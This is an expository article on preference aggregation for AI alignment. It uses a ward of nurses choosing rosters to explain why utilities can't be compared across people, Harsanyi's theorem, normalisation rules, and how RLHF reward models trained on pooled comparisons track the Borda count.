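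Examining a decision-maker's internal reasoning might help to infer what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, someone who knew what the variables stood for could tell from the code which calculation she had made, but nobody has comparable labels for a human brain.

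### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. These beliefs can't be learned from observation alone.

Inverse reinforcement learning programs commonly assume that people make random errors but choose better actions more often. This assumption rules out the anti-rational nurse but leads programs to misinterpret systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A program that accounts only for random errors can't tell whether the student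 underestimated the work or intended to finish late.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the biases from data with weaker assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough, because an anti-rational planner can also be consistent. So they further assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the program knows the true rewards for some of the tasks.

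The demonstrators were programs that moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and half of the versions also made random errors. A neural network inferred the rewards, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum reward could be earned by planning with the inferred rewards.

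| Assumption built into the program | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator is exactly optimal | 67.0% |
| Demonstrator is rational with random errors | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned without either aid | 2.6% |

The last row shows the practical effect of the impossibility result. Learning the biases did better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network introduced errors. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning method reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. No people took part, and most of the demonstrators were close to optimal, which favoured the assumption that they were. Shah and colleagues also call their assumption of consistent planning strong, since people may have different biases in different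 kinds of task.

Comparing the nurse's actions with her approvals, as in the proposal for learned proxies, also requires an assumption about which source to trust. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where a program must learn both the rewards and the model of human behaviour from one stream of data, with methods that add more knowledge of that behaviour to the model by hand.

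### Scale and zero point

Now suppose the system knows that a nurse is perfectly rational. Her utilities are still only partly identifiable, where a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the general form of this limit. Under an assumed model of behaviour, the data determine the rewards only up to changes that leave the predicted behaviour the same.

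In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive intensities of preference from choices between lotteries. For example, a nurse who prefers roster A to B and B to C might choose between getting B for certain and a draw that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.2, then B's utility is a fifth of the way from C's to A's, so her utilities for A, B and C can be 1, 0.2 and 0. If all her choices between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency axioms, she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

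But 10, 2 and 0 would describe the same choices, and so would 57, 17 and 7. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states that the utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that u can be replaced by au + b, for any positive a and any b, without changing the choices it describes. Temperature scales can be converted in the same way, which is why 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same temperature.

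Suppose the nine nurses have these utilities:

| Nurses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Next 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Last 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sum over all nine | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

A has by far the highest sum. Changing one nurse's zero point would raise or lower all three sums equally, so it wouldn't affect the result, but changing her scale can. If we multiply the last five nurses' figures by a positive number k, they still describe the same choices, but the sums become 4 + 0.5k for A, 0.8 + 1.2k for B and 1.3k for C. Roster A wins if k is below about 4.6, B wins if k is between 4.6 and 8, and C wins if k is above 8. We can't infer k from any choice a nurse could make between rosters, or between lotteries over them.

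Fitting a separate reward model to each person doesn't put their utilities on a common scale. If the developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to each nurse, the same gap in scores between two rosters means the same chance that she picks the higher-scoring one. But the size of the gap depends on both how strongly she prefers that roster and how random her answers are. A nurse who answers carefully will get larger gaps than one who answers in a hurry, even if they care equally.

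### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi began his 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* by acknowledging that the old idea of welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities had not survived its critics. His aggregation theorem then recovered a sum from three conditions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
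- The group's preferences over those lotteries satisfy the axioms too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Under these conditions there are weights w₁ to w₉ such that, apart from a constant, the group's utility is

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₉u₉

If the group must also prefer any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

We can see why if we describe each lottery by the nine nurses' expected utilities. If two lotteries have the same nine numbers, every nurse is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. W can therefore depend only on these numbers. In an even mixture of two lotteries, each nurse's expected utility is halfway between its values in the two. By the second condition, W is also halfway between its two values, and the same reasoning applies to mixtures in other proportions. W must therefore be a weighted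 sum of the nine numbers, plus a constant.

Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) says this led to a variety of later proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if Harsanyi's unanimity condition nearly holds, the group's utility is still close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Only one way of combining the utilities meets the theorem's conditions, but the conditions are open to dispute. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists several economists who debated the theorem's ethical meaning and its treatment of equality, including Peter Diamond in 1967. Diamond's objection applies, for example, when two nurses both want Christmas off. If giving the day to either nurse would be equally good, the second condition makes tossing a coin no better than giving it to the first, though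 many people would think the coin toss fairer.

Another objection is that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe people's choices under risk, which may not reflect how well off each outcome would leave them. A nurse who hates uncertainty might choose B for certain over a draw between A and C unless the draw is very likely to give her A. Her utility for B would then be close to her utility for A, even if living with B is only slightly better for her than living with C.

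The theorem also doesn't supply the weights. As stated in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), it shows only that they exist. Multiplying a nurse's utilities by 10 and dividing her weight by 10 leaves W the same, so her weight has no meaning until someone has chosen a scale for her utilities. In the ward, suppose the first four nurses have a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of k. Every positive k satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions, so the theorem allows any of the three rosters to win. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights, but it needs a further result about when the planner is indifferent. Even equal weights don't determine which roster wins until the nurses' utilities have definite scales.

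### A common unit

One way to choose the scales is to find something outside the rosters that everyone values. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines utilities as comparable if some real or constructed good can serve as a common unit, meaning that adding t units of it raises each person's utility by t, whatever that person already has.

Hours of paid leave might be such a good. Suppose each of the first four nurses would give up 10 hours to get A instead of C. If each of the other five would also give up 10 hours to get her favourite roster instead of her least favourite, k is 5 and B wins. If those five would give up only 2 hours, k is 1 and A wins. If they would give up 20 hours, k is 10 and C wins.

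Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who uses comparisons based on a common unit, and otherwise satisfies Arrow's conditions, must maximise the sum of utilities. But several units may qualify, and they can lead to different winners. If the unit is an hour of leave, a nurse with small children may value each hour more than her colleagues do, so she would give up fewer hours for the same improvement and her preferences would count for less. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their utilities measure what people feel, and they accept that choosing between units takes additional economic or ethical judgement.

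They also show that three well-known methods differ only in their choice of unit: Harsanyi's sum, the sum of utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the Nash social welfare function. The Nash function multiplies people's utilities, measured from a chosen zero point. Multiplying one nurse's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so her scale doesn't affect which roster wins, but her zero point can. With the zeros in the nurses' table, A has the largest product. If each nurse's zero is her worst roster instead, A and C both get a product of 0, and B wins.

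### Rescaling the nurses

If no outside good is available, the system can rescale each nurse's utilities by a fixed rule, called a normalisation. The last five nurses all have the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in some order, so any rule that uses only a nurse's own three numbers gives all five the same k.

| What the rule makes equal for everyone | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original figures) | 1 | A |
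| Distance from the worst roster to the average | 4 | A |
| Range, from worst to best | 5 | B |
| Variance | 5.3 | B |
| Distance from the average to the best roster | 6 | B |

Range normalisation sets each nurse's worst roster to 0 and her best to 1. The sums are then 4 for A, 4.3 for B and 4 for C, so B wins even though no nurse has changed her ranking. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives a practical argument for normalising, which is that otherwise a person who reports enormous utilities for everything can get everything. Economists have also derived this rule from formal conditions, but *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) reports that they motivate it in different ways. It also describes a rival rule, which gives everyone the same marginal utility at a poverty line.

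Amartya Sen doubted that the range rule should be called fair, because other rules are just as symmetrical. His example sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes that person's utilities add up to 1. This equalises the distance from the worst option to the average and gives the rosters scores of 3.33, 3.00 and 2.67, so A wins again.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that some of these rules better satisfy a principle of equal say, which it applies mainly to moral theories but also considers relevant to people. Sen's alternative does badly by this standard. If one nurse loves one roster, with utilities 1, 0.2 and 0, and another hates one, with utilities 1, 0.8 and 0, their preferences are mirror images, but Sen's rule gives the first nurse 1.5 times as much weight as the second. Equalising the distance from the average to the best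 favours the second nurse instead. Normalising by range or variance treats the two alike. The article then defines equal say precisely in two ways. Range normalisation follows from one definition under reasonable assumptions, while variance normalisation follows from both, so the article tentatively prefers variance.

When software drafts the options, variance normalisation has the disadvantage that duplicate options can affect it. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, an online post, compares normalisations partly by whether they are indifferent to cloned options. If the system adds an identical copy of roster A, every nurse's range stays the same, but variance normalisation raises k from 5.3 to about 5.5. This doesn't change the winner here, but it could in a closer contest.

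Rescaling by rank gives every nurse 0 for her last choice, 0.5 for her second and 1 for her first. The sums are half the Borda counts, so B wins with 5.5. This method needs no information about intensity, so errors in measuring it can't affect the outcome. But it assumes that everyone's second choice lies exactly halfway between the other two, which raises B from 0.2 to 0.5 for the first four nurses.

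All these rules also depend on which options the system measures. Suppose it adds a roster D, which the first four nurses value at 0 and the other five at −0.9. D is nobody's first choice, but it widens the five nurses' range from 0.2 to 1.2. Range normalisation then gives A 8.17, B 5.55 and C 4.83, so A wins instead of B. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that any such rule can produce cycles if one applies it separately to each set of options. The paper favours normalising over all the choices a person might face, weighted by their probability. A nurse would then have more influence in the months she cares about most, but the calculation is much harder.

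Even if everyone agrees on the arithmetic, they still face an ethical choice. Someone could use range normalisation because they believe the gap between best and worst options matters equally to everyone. They could accept that some people care much more, but think it unfair to let them dominate. Or they could deny that there is any fact about who cares more, and treat the rule as a convention for reaching agreement. If the four nurses who favour A do have five times as much at stake, someone who holds the second view is deliberately disregarding most of that difference. A hospital might have good reason to do that, but it can't derive the reason from the nurses' utilities.

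### Whether rankings avoid the comparison

Using only rankings, as Arrow did, doesn't avoid these problems if the group also claims that its decision made people better off overall. Suppose the hospital replaces A with B because five of the nine nurses prefer it. In the original figures, the first four nurses lose 0.8 each, or 3.2 in total, and the other five gain 0.7 in total. The change increases total welfare only if k is greater than 3.2/0.7, or about 4.6. If the hospital claims that the change made the ward better off overall, it is therefore claiming that k is above this threshold, even though nobody specified a value for k.

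Majority voting in effect rescales each nurse's utilities for every pair of rosters so that her preference always has a strength of 1. For the first four nurses, the gap of 0.8 between A and B counts the same as the gap of 0.2 between B and C. This is range normalisation applied to two options at a time. Because the scales change from one pair to the next, majority preferences can form a cycle, which cannot happen when rosters are ranked by the sum of utilities on a fixed scale.

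Ordinal rules do avoid the comparison if the hospital makes no claim about welfare. It could hold that each nurse is entitled to an equal vote however much she stands to gain or lose, as citizens are in an election. This view of fairness is defensible, but it doesn't settle which rule to use, since plurality elects A and the Borda count elects B. And if the original figures happen to be on a common scale, choosing B would give the ward a total welfare of only 2.0, compared with 4.5 for A.

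## Proofs about what votes reveal and what more to ask

A nurse's choice between two rosters doesn't show how strongly she prefers one of them, but many choices might. If people choose less consistently when they care less, an option's share of the votes gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. RLHF relies on this when it turns comparisons into scores. However, its datasets usually pool answers without recording which came from the same person, and no amount of extra data can restore the information this loses.

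### Why pooled votes hide average utility

Suppose people choose between options y and z according to the Bradley–Terry model, each with their own utilities. A quarter of them prefer y by 2.94, so they choose it 95% of the time. The rest prefer z by 0.62 and choose y 35% of the time. The overall share for y is 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 35% = 50%, the same as if everyone were indifferent. But the average utility difference is 0.25 × 2.94 − 0.75 × 0.62, or 0.27 in favour of y. If we reverse everyone's preferences, the vote is still 50–50, but z has the higher average utility.

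| A quarter prefer y by | Three quarters prefer y by | Share of votes for y | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | −0.62 | 50% | +0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| −2.94 | 0.62 | 50% | −0.27 |

It is impossible to tell these populations apart by their votes because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out as preferences get stronger. A preference of 2.94 is almost five times as strong as one of 0.62, but it moves the chance of choosing y only three times as far from 50% (by 45 points instead of 15). So the minority's strong preference exactly cancels the weak preference of a group three times as large.

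This wouldn't happen if the chance of choosing y were linear in the utility difference, d. If each person chose y with probability ½ + cd, for some constant c, the share of votes for y would be ½ plus c times the average of d, so the vote would reveal the average. Halpern and colleagues explain that any other relationship allows populations with identical votes and different average utilities. A linear relationship can't hold for all utility differences, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1.

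*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons can't even determine which option has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had already proved this for people who always choose the option they prefer, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang had proved it for the Bradley–Terry model.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups who compare summaries of a text. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second group swaps the values of the long and short summaries, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of the votes against each of the others, so a system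 trained on the pooled votes favours it. The votes also don't show that the medium summary is worth 1 to everybody, which is why someone who wanted to protect the worst-off group might welcome this result.

### Linking answers from the same person

A developer can learn more by recording which answers came from the same person. If everyone is indifferent between y and z, a person who answers the question twice chooses y both times with probability 25%. In the first population in the table, this probability is 0.25 × 0.95² + 0.75 × 0.35², or about 32%. The higher figure shows that people have different preferences.

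Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers to estimate how much utility differences vary and to correct the training for that variation. The correction is approximate, and it can't settle this 50–50 vote because the population with the reversed preferences also chooses y twice 32% of the time.

A system can recover the average utility difference, which can't be read from pooled votes, if it gets one answer from every type of person. Suppose a population has four equally common types, one that prefers y by 2.94 and three that prefer z by 0.62. If one person of each type answers, all four choose y with probability 0.95 × 0.35³, or 4.1%, and all four choose z with probability 0.05 × 0.65³, or 1.4%. Unanimous votes for y are therefore 2.97 times as common as unanimous votes for z. The natural logarithm of 2.97 is 1.09, and dividing by four gives the average difference, 0.27. This works because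 each person's odds of choosing y under the Bradley–Terry model are e^d, where d is their utility for y minus their utility for z, so multiplying the odds adds the differences.

The method ignores the 95% of cases in which the four people disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, when there are more than three types, any method that trains a language model directly on comparisons must ignore such cases if it is to reach the best result with enough data. They suggest fitting a reward model to each type and averaging the models' scores, which resembles the first step in building proxies. Either way, the figure of 0.27 is right only if all four types answer with equal care.

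### Asking about trade-offs

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the proof relies on much stronger assumptions. It assumes that a list of numbers describes each option's features, and that a person's utility for an option is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the weight the person gives that feature. Each person's squared weights must add up to 1, and people must always choose the option with the higher utility. The system must also be able to ask about any trade-off between features.

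Suppose nurses vote between two rosters, each described by two features, its stability and its number of free weekends. About 60% of the nurses care only about stability, so their weights are (1, 0), and about 40% care only about free weekends, so their weights are (0, 1). A roster that is better on both features gets every vote. A roster with more stability but fewer free weekends gets about 60% of the votes, however large the difference in weekends.

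The system asks each nurse about one randomly chosen trade-off, represented as an arrow of length one whose coordinates are the changes in stability and weekends. It then multiplies each arrow by the share of nurses who accept that trade-off, averages over all directions, and multiplies the result by π. (With more than two features, a different constant replaces π.) This gives (0.6, 0.4), the nurses' average weights. With these weights, giving up one unit of stability for three units of weekends raises average utility by 3 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.6, although 60% of the nurses would vote against it.

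The requirement that the squared weights add up to 1 is a normalisation like those in the previous section. If the nurses who want weekends cared twice as much as the others, they would still give the same answers, but the true average weights would be (0.6, 0.8). The theorem avoids the impossibility result by assuming how people's intensities compare, which their votes don't reveal.

One comparison per person still can't show how much people disagree. Suppose half the nurses like stability and the other half dislike it equally, with weights of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Every comparison then splits 50–50. The same happens if they disagree about weekends instead. To distinguish the two cases, the system can ask each nurse whether she would accept two more units of stability with one more unit of weekends, and then whether she would accept them with one fewer. Each nurse gives the same answer to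 both questions if the disagreement is about stability, and different answers if it is about weekends.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to determine the whole distribution of weights. One graded comparison per person, which asks whether they prefer an option by more than a set amount, is also enough for almost any such amount. The result for two comparisons still holds if people make random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Estimating finer details of the distribution takes more people.

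According to Halpern and colleagues, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reached a similar conclusion for a linear model with Bradley–Terry answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the remedy of Chidambaram and colleagues as ternary feedback, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also mentions rankings. Both descriptions are consistent with asking for two comparisons, because a person who ranks three options also provides several linked comparisons.

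### Why equality needs more information

Suppose option y gives everyone a utility of 2, while option z gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. In this example from Halpern and colleagues, both options have an average of 2, but an egalitarian would prefer y. If we take one person from each half, the Nash function, which multiplies utilities, gives 2 × 2 = 4 for y and 3 × 1 = 3 for z. Ge and colleagues consider subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. This also favours y, because everyone gets the same utility from it.

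If each person compares the two options once, half choose y and half choose z. The vote would be the same if y were the divisive option and z were worth 2 to everyone. Asking each person exactly how much they prefer one option to the other wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, because in both, half prefer y by 1 and half prefer z by 1.

The difference is each person's zero point, which comparisons never reveal. The linear model sets it by assuming that an option that scores 0 on every feature is worth 0 to everyone. Two comparisons per person are then enough to choose between y and z on egalitarian grounds, but only if we accept that shared zero.

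### Choosing the best of three

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which people's utilities for the options follow a joint normal distribution. The utilities may be correlated, so a nurse who likes one flexible roster may be more likely to like another. Given the correlations, a system can use her past choices to predict her future ones.

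Pairwise votes can't reveal these correlations. Suppose the options are A, C and an almost identical copy of A, and that all three have the same average utility. Every pairwise vote then splits 50–50. When people choose the best of the three, about half choose C and a quarter choose each version of A. If the utilities were instead uncorrelated and equally variable, each option would get a third of the votes, but the pairwise votes would still split 50–50.

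Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, in their model, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit any set of pairwise results. If people instead choose the best of three options, only one combination fits, apart from the overall scale and any amount added to all of a person's utilities.

The assumption of a normal distribution matters because such a distribution is symmetric, so a majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility. That rules out populations like the one in the opening example, where a minority's strong preference outweighs a majority's weak one.

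Halpern and colleagues note that the time a person takes to compare two options can show how strongly they prefer one, so response times may provide information about intensity without any extra questions. If people answer faster when they care more, the quarter who strongly prefer y would stand out from the rest. But a nurse might also answer quickly because her shift is about to start, so the system would need a record of how quickly she usually answers.

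### How hard it is to choose the questions

If a group has already agreed on a voting rule, it can ask for only the information needed to find the winner. Suppose the ward uses plurality, with ties going to the roster that comes first alphabetically. Four nurses favour A, three favour C and two favour B. Six ballots are enough to show that A wins: all four for A, one for C and one for B. Even if the other three ballots all went to B or all went to C, that roster would only tie with A, and A wins ties. But choosing these six ballots requires knowing in advance how people will vote.

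Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Vote Elicitation*, ask how hard it would be to choose which ballots to collect, even knowing in advance how everyone would vote. This is easy for plurality, where one can start with the winner's supporters and then take one supporter of each rival in turn. For the Borda count and several other rules, deciding whether a given number of ballots can settle the result is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

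Their proof for approval voting, where each voter approves any number of options, shows where the difficulty comes from. Consider this small election, which follows their construction:

| Voter | Approved options |
|---|---|
| 1 | W |
| 2 | W, D, E, F |
| 3 | W, G, H, I |
| 4 | W, F, G, H |

The ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 settle the result, because W has 3 votes and no rival has more than 1. With voter 4's ballot instead of voter 3's, F would already have 2 votes and could tie with W. The system needs ballots whose approvals overlap as little as possible. In large elections, choosing them amounts to finding a small collection of three-member sets that covers every item on a list, a standard NP-complete problem.

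In a runoff, it can be hard even to know when to stop asking. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether a candidate could still lose is NP-complete, even if only one ballot is missing. These are worst-case results about large elections, but a computer can easily check every possibility for nine nurses and three rosters. Conitzer and Sandholm also warn that questions can reveal how other people voted, which could let a nurse work out her colleagues' answers and change her own strategically.

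### Asking about the greatest possible loss

*Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (Lu and Boutilier, 2011) proposes a way to choose a provisional winner from incomplete rankings. An option's maximum regret is the largest amount by which another option could outscore it once the missing answers are filled in. The provisional winner is the option with the smallest maximum regret.

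Suppose the ward uses the Borda count, but the system knows only each nurse's favourite. To calculate the largest possible lead of C over A, we complete each nurse's ranking in the way that is worst for A:

- A's four supporters put C second. Each gives C 1 point and A 2, which costs C 4 points of its lead.
- C's three supporters put A last. Each gives C 2 points and A none, which adds 6.
- B's two supporters put C second and A last, which adds 2.

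C could therefore beat A by 4 points. The same calculation for every pair gives this table:

| Provisional winner | Largest lead of A | Largest lead of B | Largest lead of C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 9 | – | 8 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 5 | – | 7 |

A has the smallest maximum regret, so it becomes the provisional winner. The system then needs a question that could reduce this regret. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a strategy for a single user that considers only the current choice and the rival that could beat it by the most, and picks the question that could most reduce the gap between them. Lu and Boutilier likewise use the regret calculation to decide which voter to ask and what to ask.

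Here the relevant rosters are A and C. C's possible lead over A falls by 1 point if a supporter of A puts C last or a supporter of C puts A second, but by 2 if a supporter of B prefers A to C. The system therefore asks one of B's supporters whether she prefers A or C.

If she chose A, A's maximum regret would fall from 4 to 2. In the ward's actual profile she chooses C, so A's regret stays at 4 and C's falls from 7 to 5. A remains the provisional winner after this first round. When B's other supporter also chooses C, C's regret falls to 3, and C becomes the provisional winner.

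With complete rankings, however, B wins with 11 points, and the others get 8 each. Learning the second choices of three of A's supporters and three of C's would be enough to guarantee that no roster outscores B. The strategy started elsewhere because it selects questions by the largest reduction they could produce, before anyone has answered them. In experiments on random and real data, Lu and Boutilier could often determine the winner after voters had revealed a fairly small part of their preferences.

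The option with the smallest maximum regret may even be certain to lose. In one of their examples, 41 voters each give one point to each of their top two options. A compromise option gets 20 points whatever the missing answers are, while at least one of two rivals must get 21 or more. The compromise can finish at most 11 points behind the winner, but either rival could finish 21 behind.

*Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019) describes this approach as the most pessimistic way to treat missing answers. An alternative is to treat both answers to each missing comparison as equally likely. In the ward, this would initially give A 10.5 expected points, C 9 and B 7.5. Both approaches measure losses in points under the chosen voting rule, so even a regret of zero doesn't guarantee high welfare.

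Whoever chooses the questions can also influence the winner. A manager who wanted roster C could stop after asking B's two supporters, since C is the provisional winner at that point. *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) shows that, for commonly used rules of this kind, a computer can quickly work out whether some choice of questions would make a particular option win.

The choice of comparisons also matters in ordinary preference training, because the fitted scores follow the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 of them, changing only how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top option.

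### Answers, options and people outside the proofs

Lu and Boutilier's method assumes that every answer is correct and stays correct. If a nurse chooses A over C on Monday and C over A on Friday, no ranking fits both answers, and the method has no rule for choosing which to keep. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random errors but not for preferences that change between questions. Later studies show that people's answers can be unstable.

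A question that allows only two answers also makes people with no preference appear to disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* asks whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences between people, the effect of forcing them to choose, or both. A ward could reduce this ambiguity by letting nurses answer that they don't mind.

New options cause a different problem. Suppose the system knows all nine rankings of A, B and C, so that B wins with a maximum regret of 0, and then someone proposes roster D. If every nurse might put D first, B's maximum regret rises to 16 points. The linear model can predict the nurses' utilities for D without asking them again, but only if the listed features include everything they care about. If D requires them to work at another hospital and location isn't a feature, the model can't use their earlier answers to predict how much that matters to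 them.

The theorems about populations also assume that the people who answer are a random sample of everyone the system serves. Halpern and colleagues list the step from annotators to all users among the generalisations a reward model must make. If B's two supporters work nights and never see the questions, the other seven nurses give A 8 Borda points, B 7 and C 6. A also beats each of the others by 4 votes to 3, and asking those seven more questions would not reveal that B wins among all nine nurses.

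## Proofs about aggregating comparisons in one step

Ordinary RLHF combines people's comparisons in a single step. It fits one score to each option, and nobody changes an answer after seeing the result. If the reward model can give every option any score, this step is equivalent to a classical voting rule, so researchers can prove its strengths and weaknesses before anyone trains a system.

### Why fitted scores follow the Borda count

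Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer option y to option z, and suppose the system compares every pair equally often. Let r(y) be the score of option y in the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The model's predicted share for y against z is then σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The proof has three steps.

1. At the best fit, a tiny change in one option's score can't improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each option y, Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z), where both sums run over all the other options z. The total share of votes that the model predicts for y therefore equals the total share that y actually gets.
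2. The right-hand side is y's Borda count divided by the number of voters, since each voter gives y one point for every option ranked below it.
3. Add ½ to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself. The sum on the left now covers the same list of options for every y, and it rises whenever r(y) rises. So one option has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

This explains the fitted scores for the original nurses' profile, where B came first and A tied with C. B gets 5/9 of the votes against A and 6/9 against C, which add up to 11/9, while A and C each get 8/9. C beats A by 5 votes to 4, but C gets only 3 votes against B while A gets 4, so A and C have the same total.

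Ernst Zermelo published the equation in step 1 in 1929, in a paper on ranking chess players. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) stated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They treat the annotator's identity as one kind of hidden context, which is anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, a separate score for each option, and a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

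They give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

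Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over those with narrower but deeper support. That may suit a ward's roster. Critics object that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones, which is a more serious objection for a system that writes stories.

A similar calculation shows that the choice of comparisons can change the ranking even when the nurses' opinions stay the same. If some options come up more often than others, each option's score follows its average share of votes against a randomly drawn opponent. Suppose A and C come up equally often, and A does better against B than C does. Then A outranks C if B comes up more often than they do, and C outranks A if B comes up less often.

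### Reducing the labels to majority votes

Developers often replace all the answers for each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues show that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the original profile, B wins two contests, C wins one and A wins none, so the tie disappears and C ranks above A.

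The majority labels don't record how large each majority was, so a 5–4 split counts as much as a unanimous vote. When the labels form a consistent order, larger gaps between scores always improve the fit, so the scores grow without limit unless the developer penalises large ones. In the ward with a majority cycle, each roster wins one contest, so all three tie. The Borda count separates them, with 10 points for B, 9 for A and 8 for C.

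### Near-duplicate answers

Near-copies can change fitted scores as well as plurality results. In the original profile, rosters A and C tie with Borda counts of 8. Suppose the scheduling system drafts a near-copy of roster B, and the nurses split evenly between the two versions. A's count rises to 12 and C's to 11, so A outranks C. If the system copies A instead, C gets 13 and A gets 12.5, so C outranks A.

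Copies can change the winner too. In the ward with a majority cycle, B wins the Borda count with one version of each roster. With three extra copies of B, A wins with 24 points to 23.5 for each version of B, because A beats B and so wins another contest for every copy added. The Copeland rule is even more sensitive here, because one extra copy of A breaks the three-way tie in favour of C, which beats both versions of A.

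Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that uses a measure of distance between responses. Each candidate's weight is the probability that it is the nearest candidate to a point drawn at random from the space of possible responses. The system multiplies each comparison by the weights of the two candidates involved. Two near-copies then share roughly the weight one would have alone. If preferences vary smoothly with distance and the fit includes a small penalty on large scores, adding a close enough copy changes the other scores by an arbitrarily small amount.

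The difficulty with this repair is choosing the distance, because the ranking depends on it. Suppose the ward measures rosters by the share of shifts that nurses can swap, with A at 0%, B at 50% and C at 100%. A random point on this scale is nearest to B half the time, to A a quarter of the time and to C a quarter of the time. With those weights, A outranks C even though none of the rosters are copies. If the ward instead compares only the weekend arrangements, A and B are identical and get a weight of a quarter each, while C gets half and outranks A.

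The guarantee doesn't cover the weekend measure, because the distance between A and B is zero even though the nurses have different views on them. This problem is easy to notice with three rosters. A developer who uses a neural network to measure the distance between millions of texts would find it much harder to check whether nearby texts always get similar reactions.

### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

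The Borda count never ranks y above z if everyone prefers z to y. A reward model can lose this property if it calculates scores from features instead of storing a separate score for each option. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward models.

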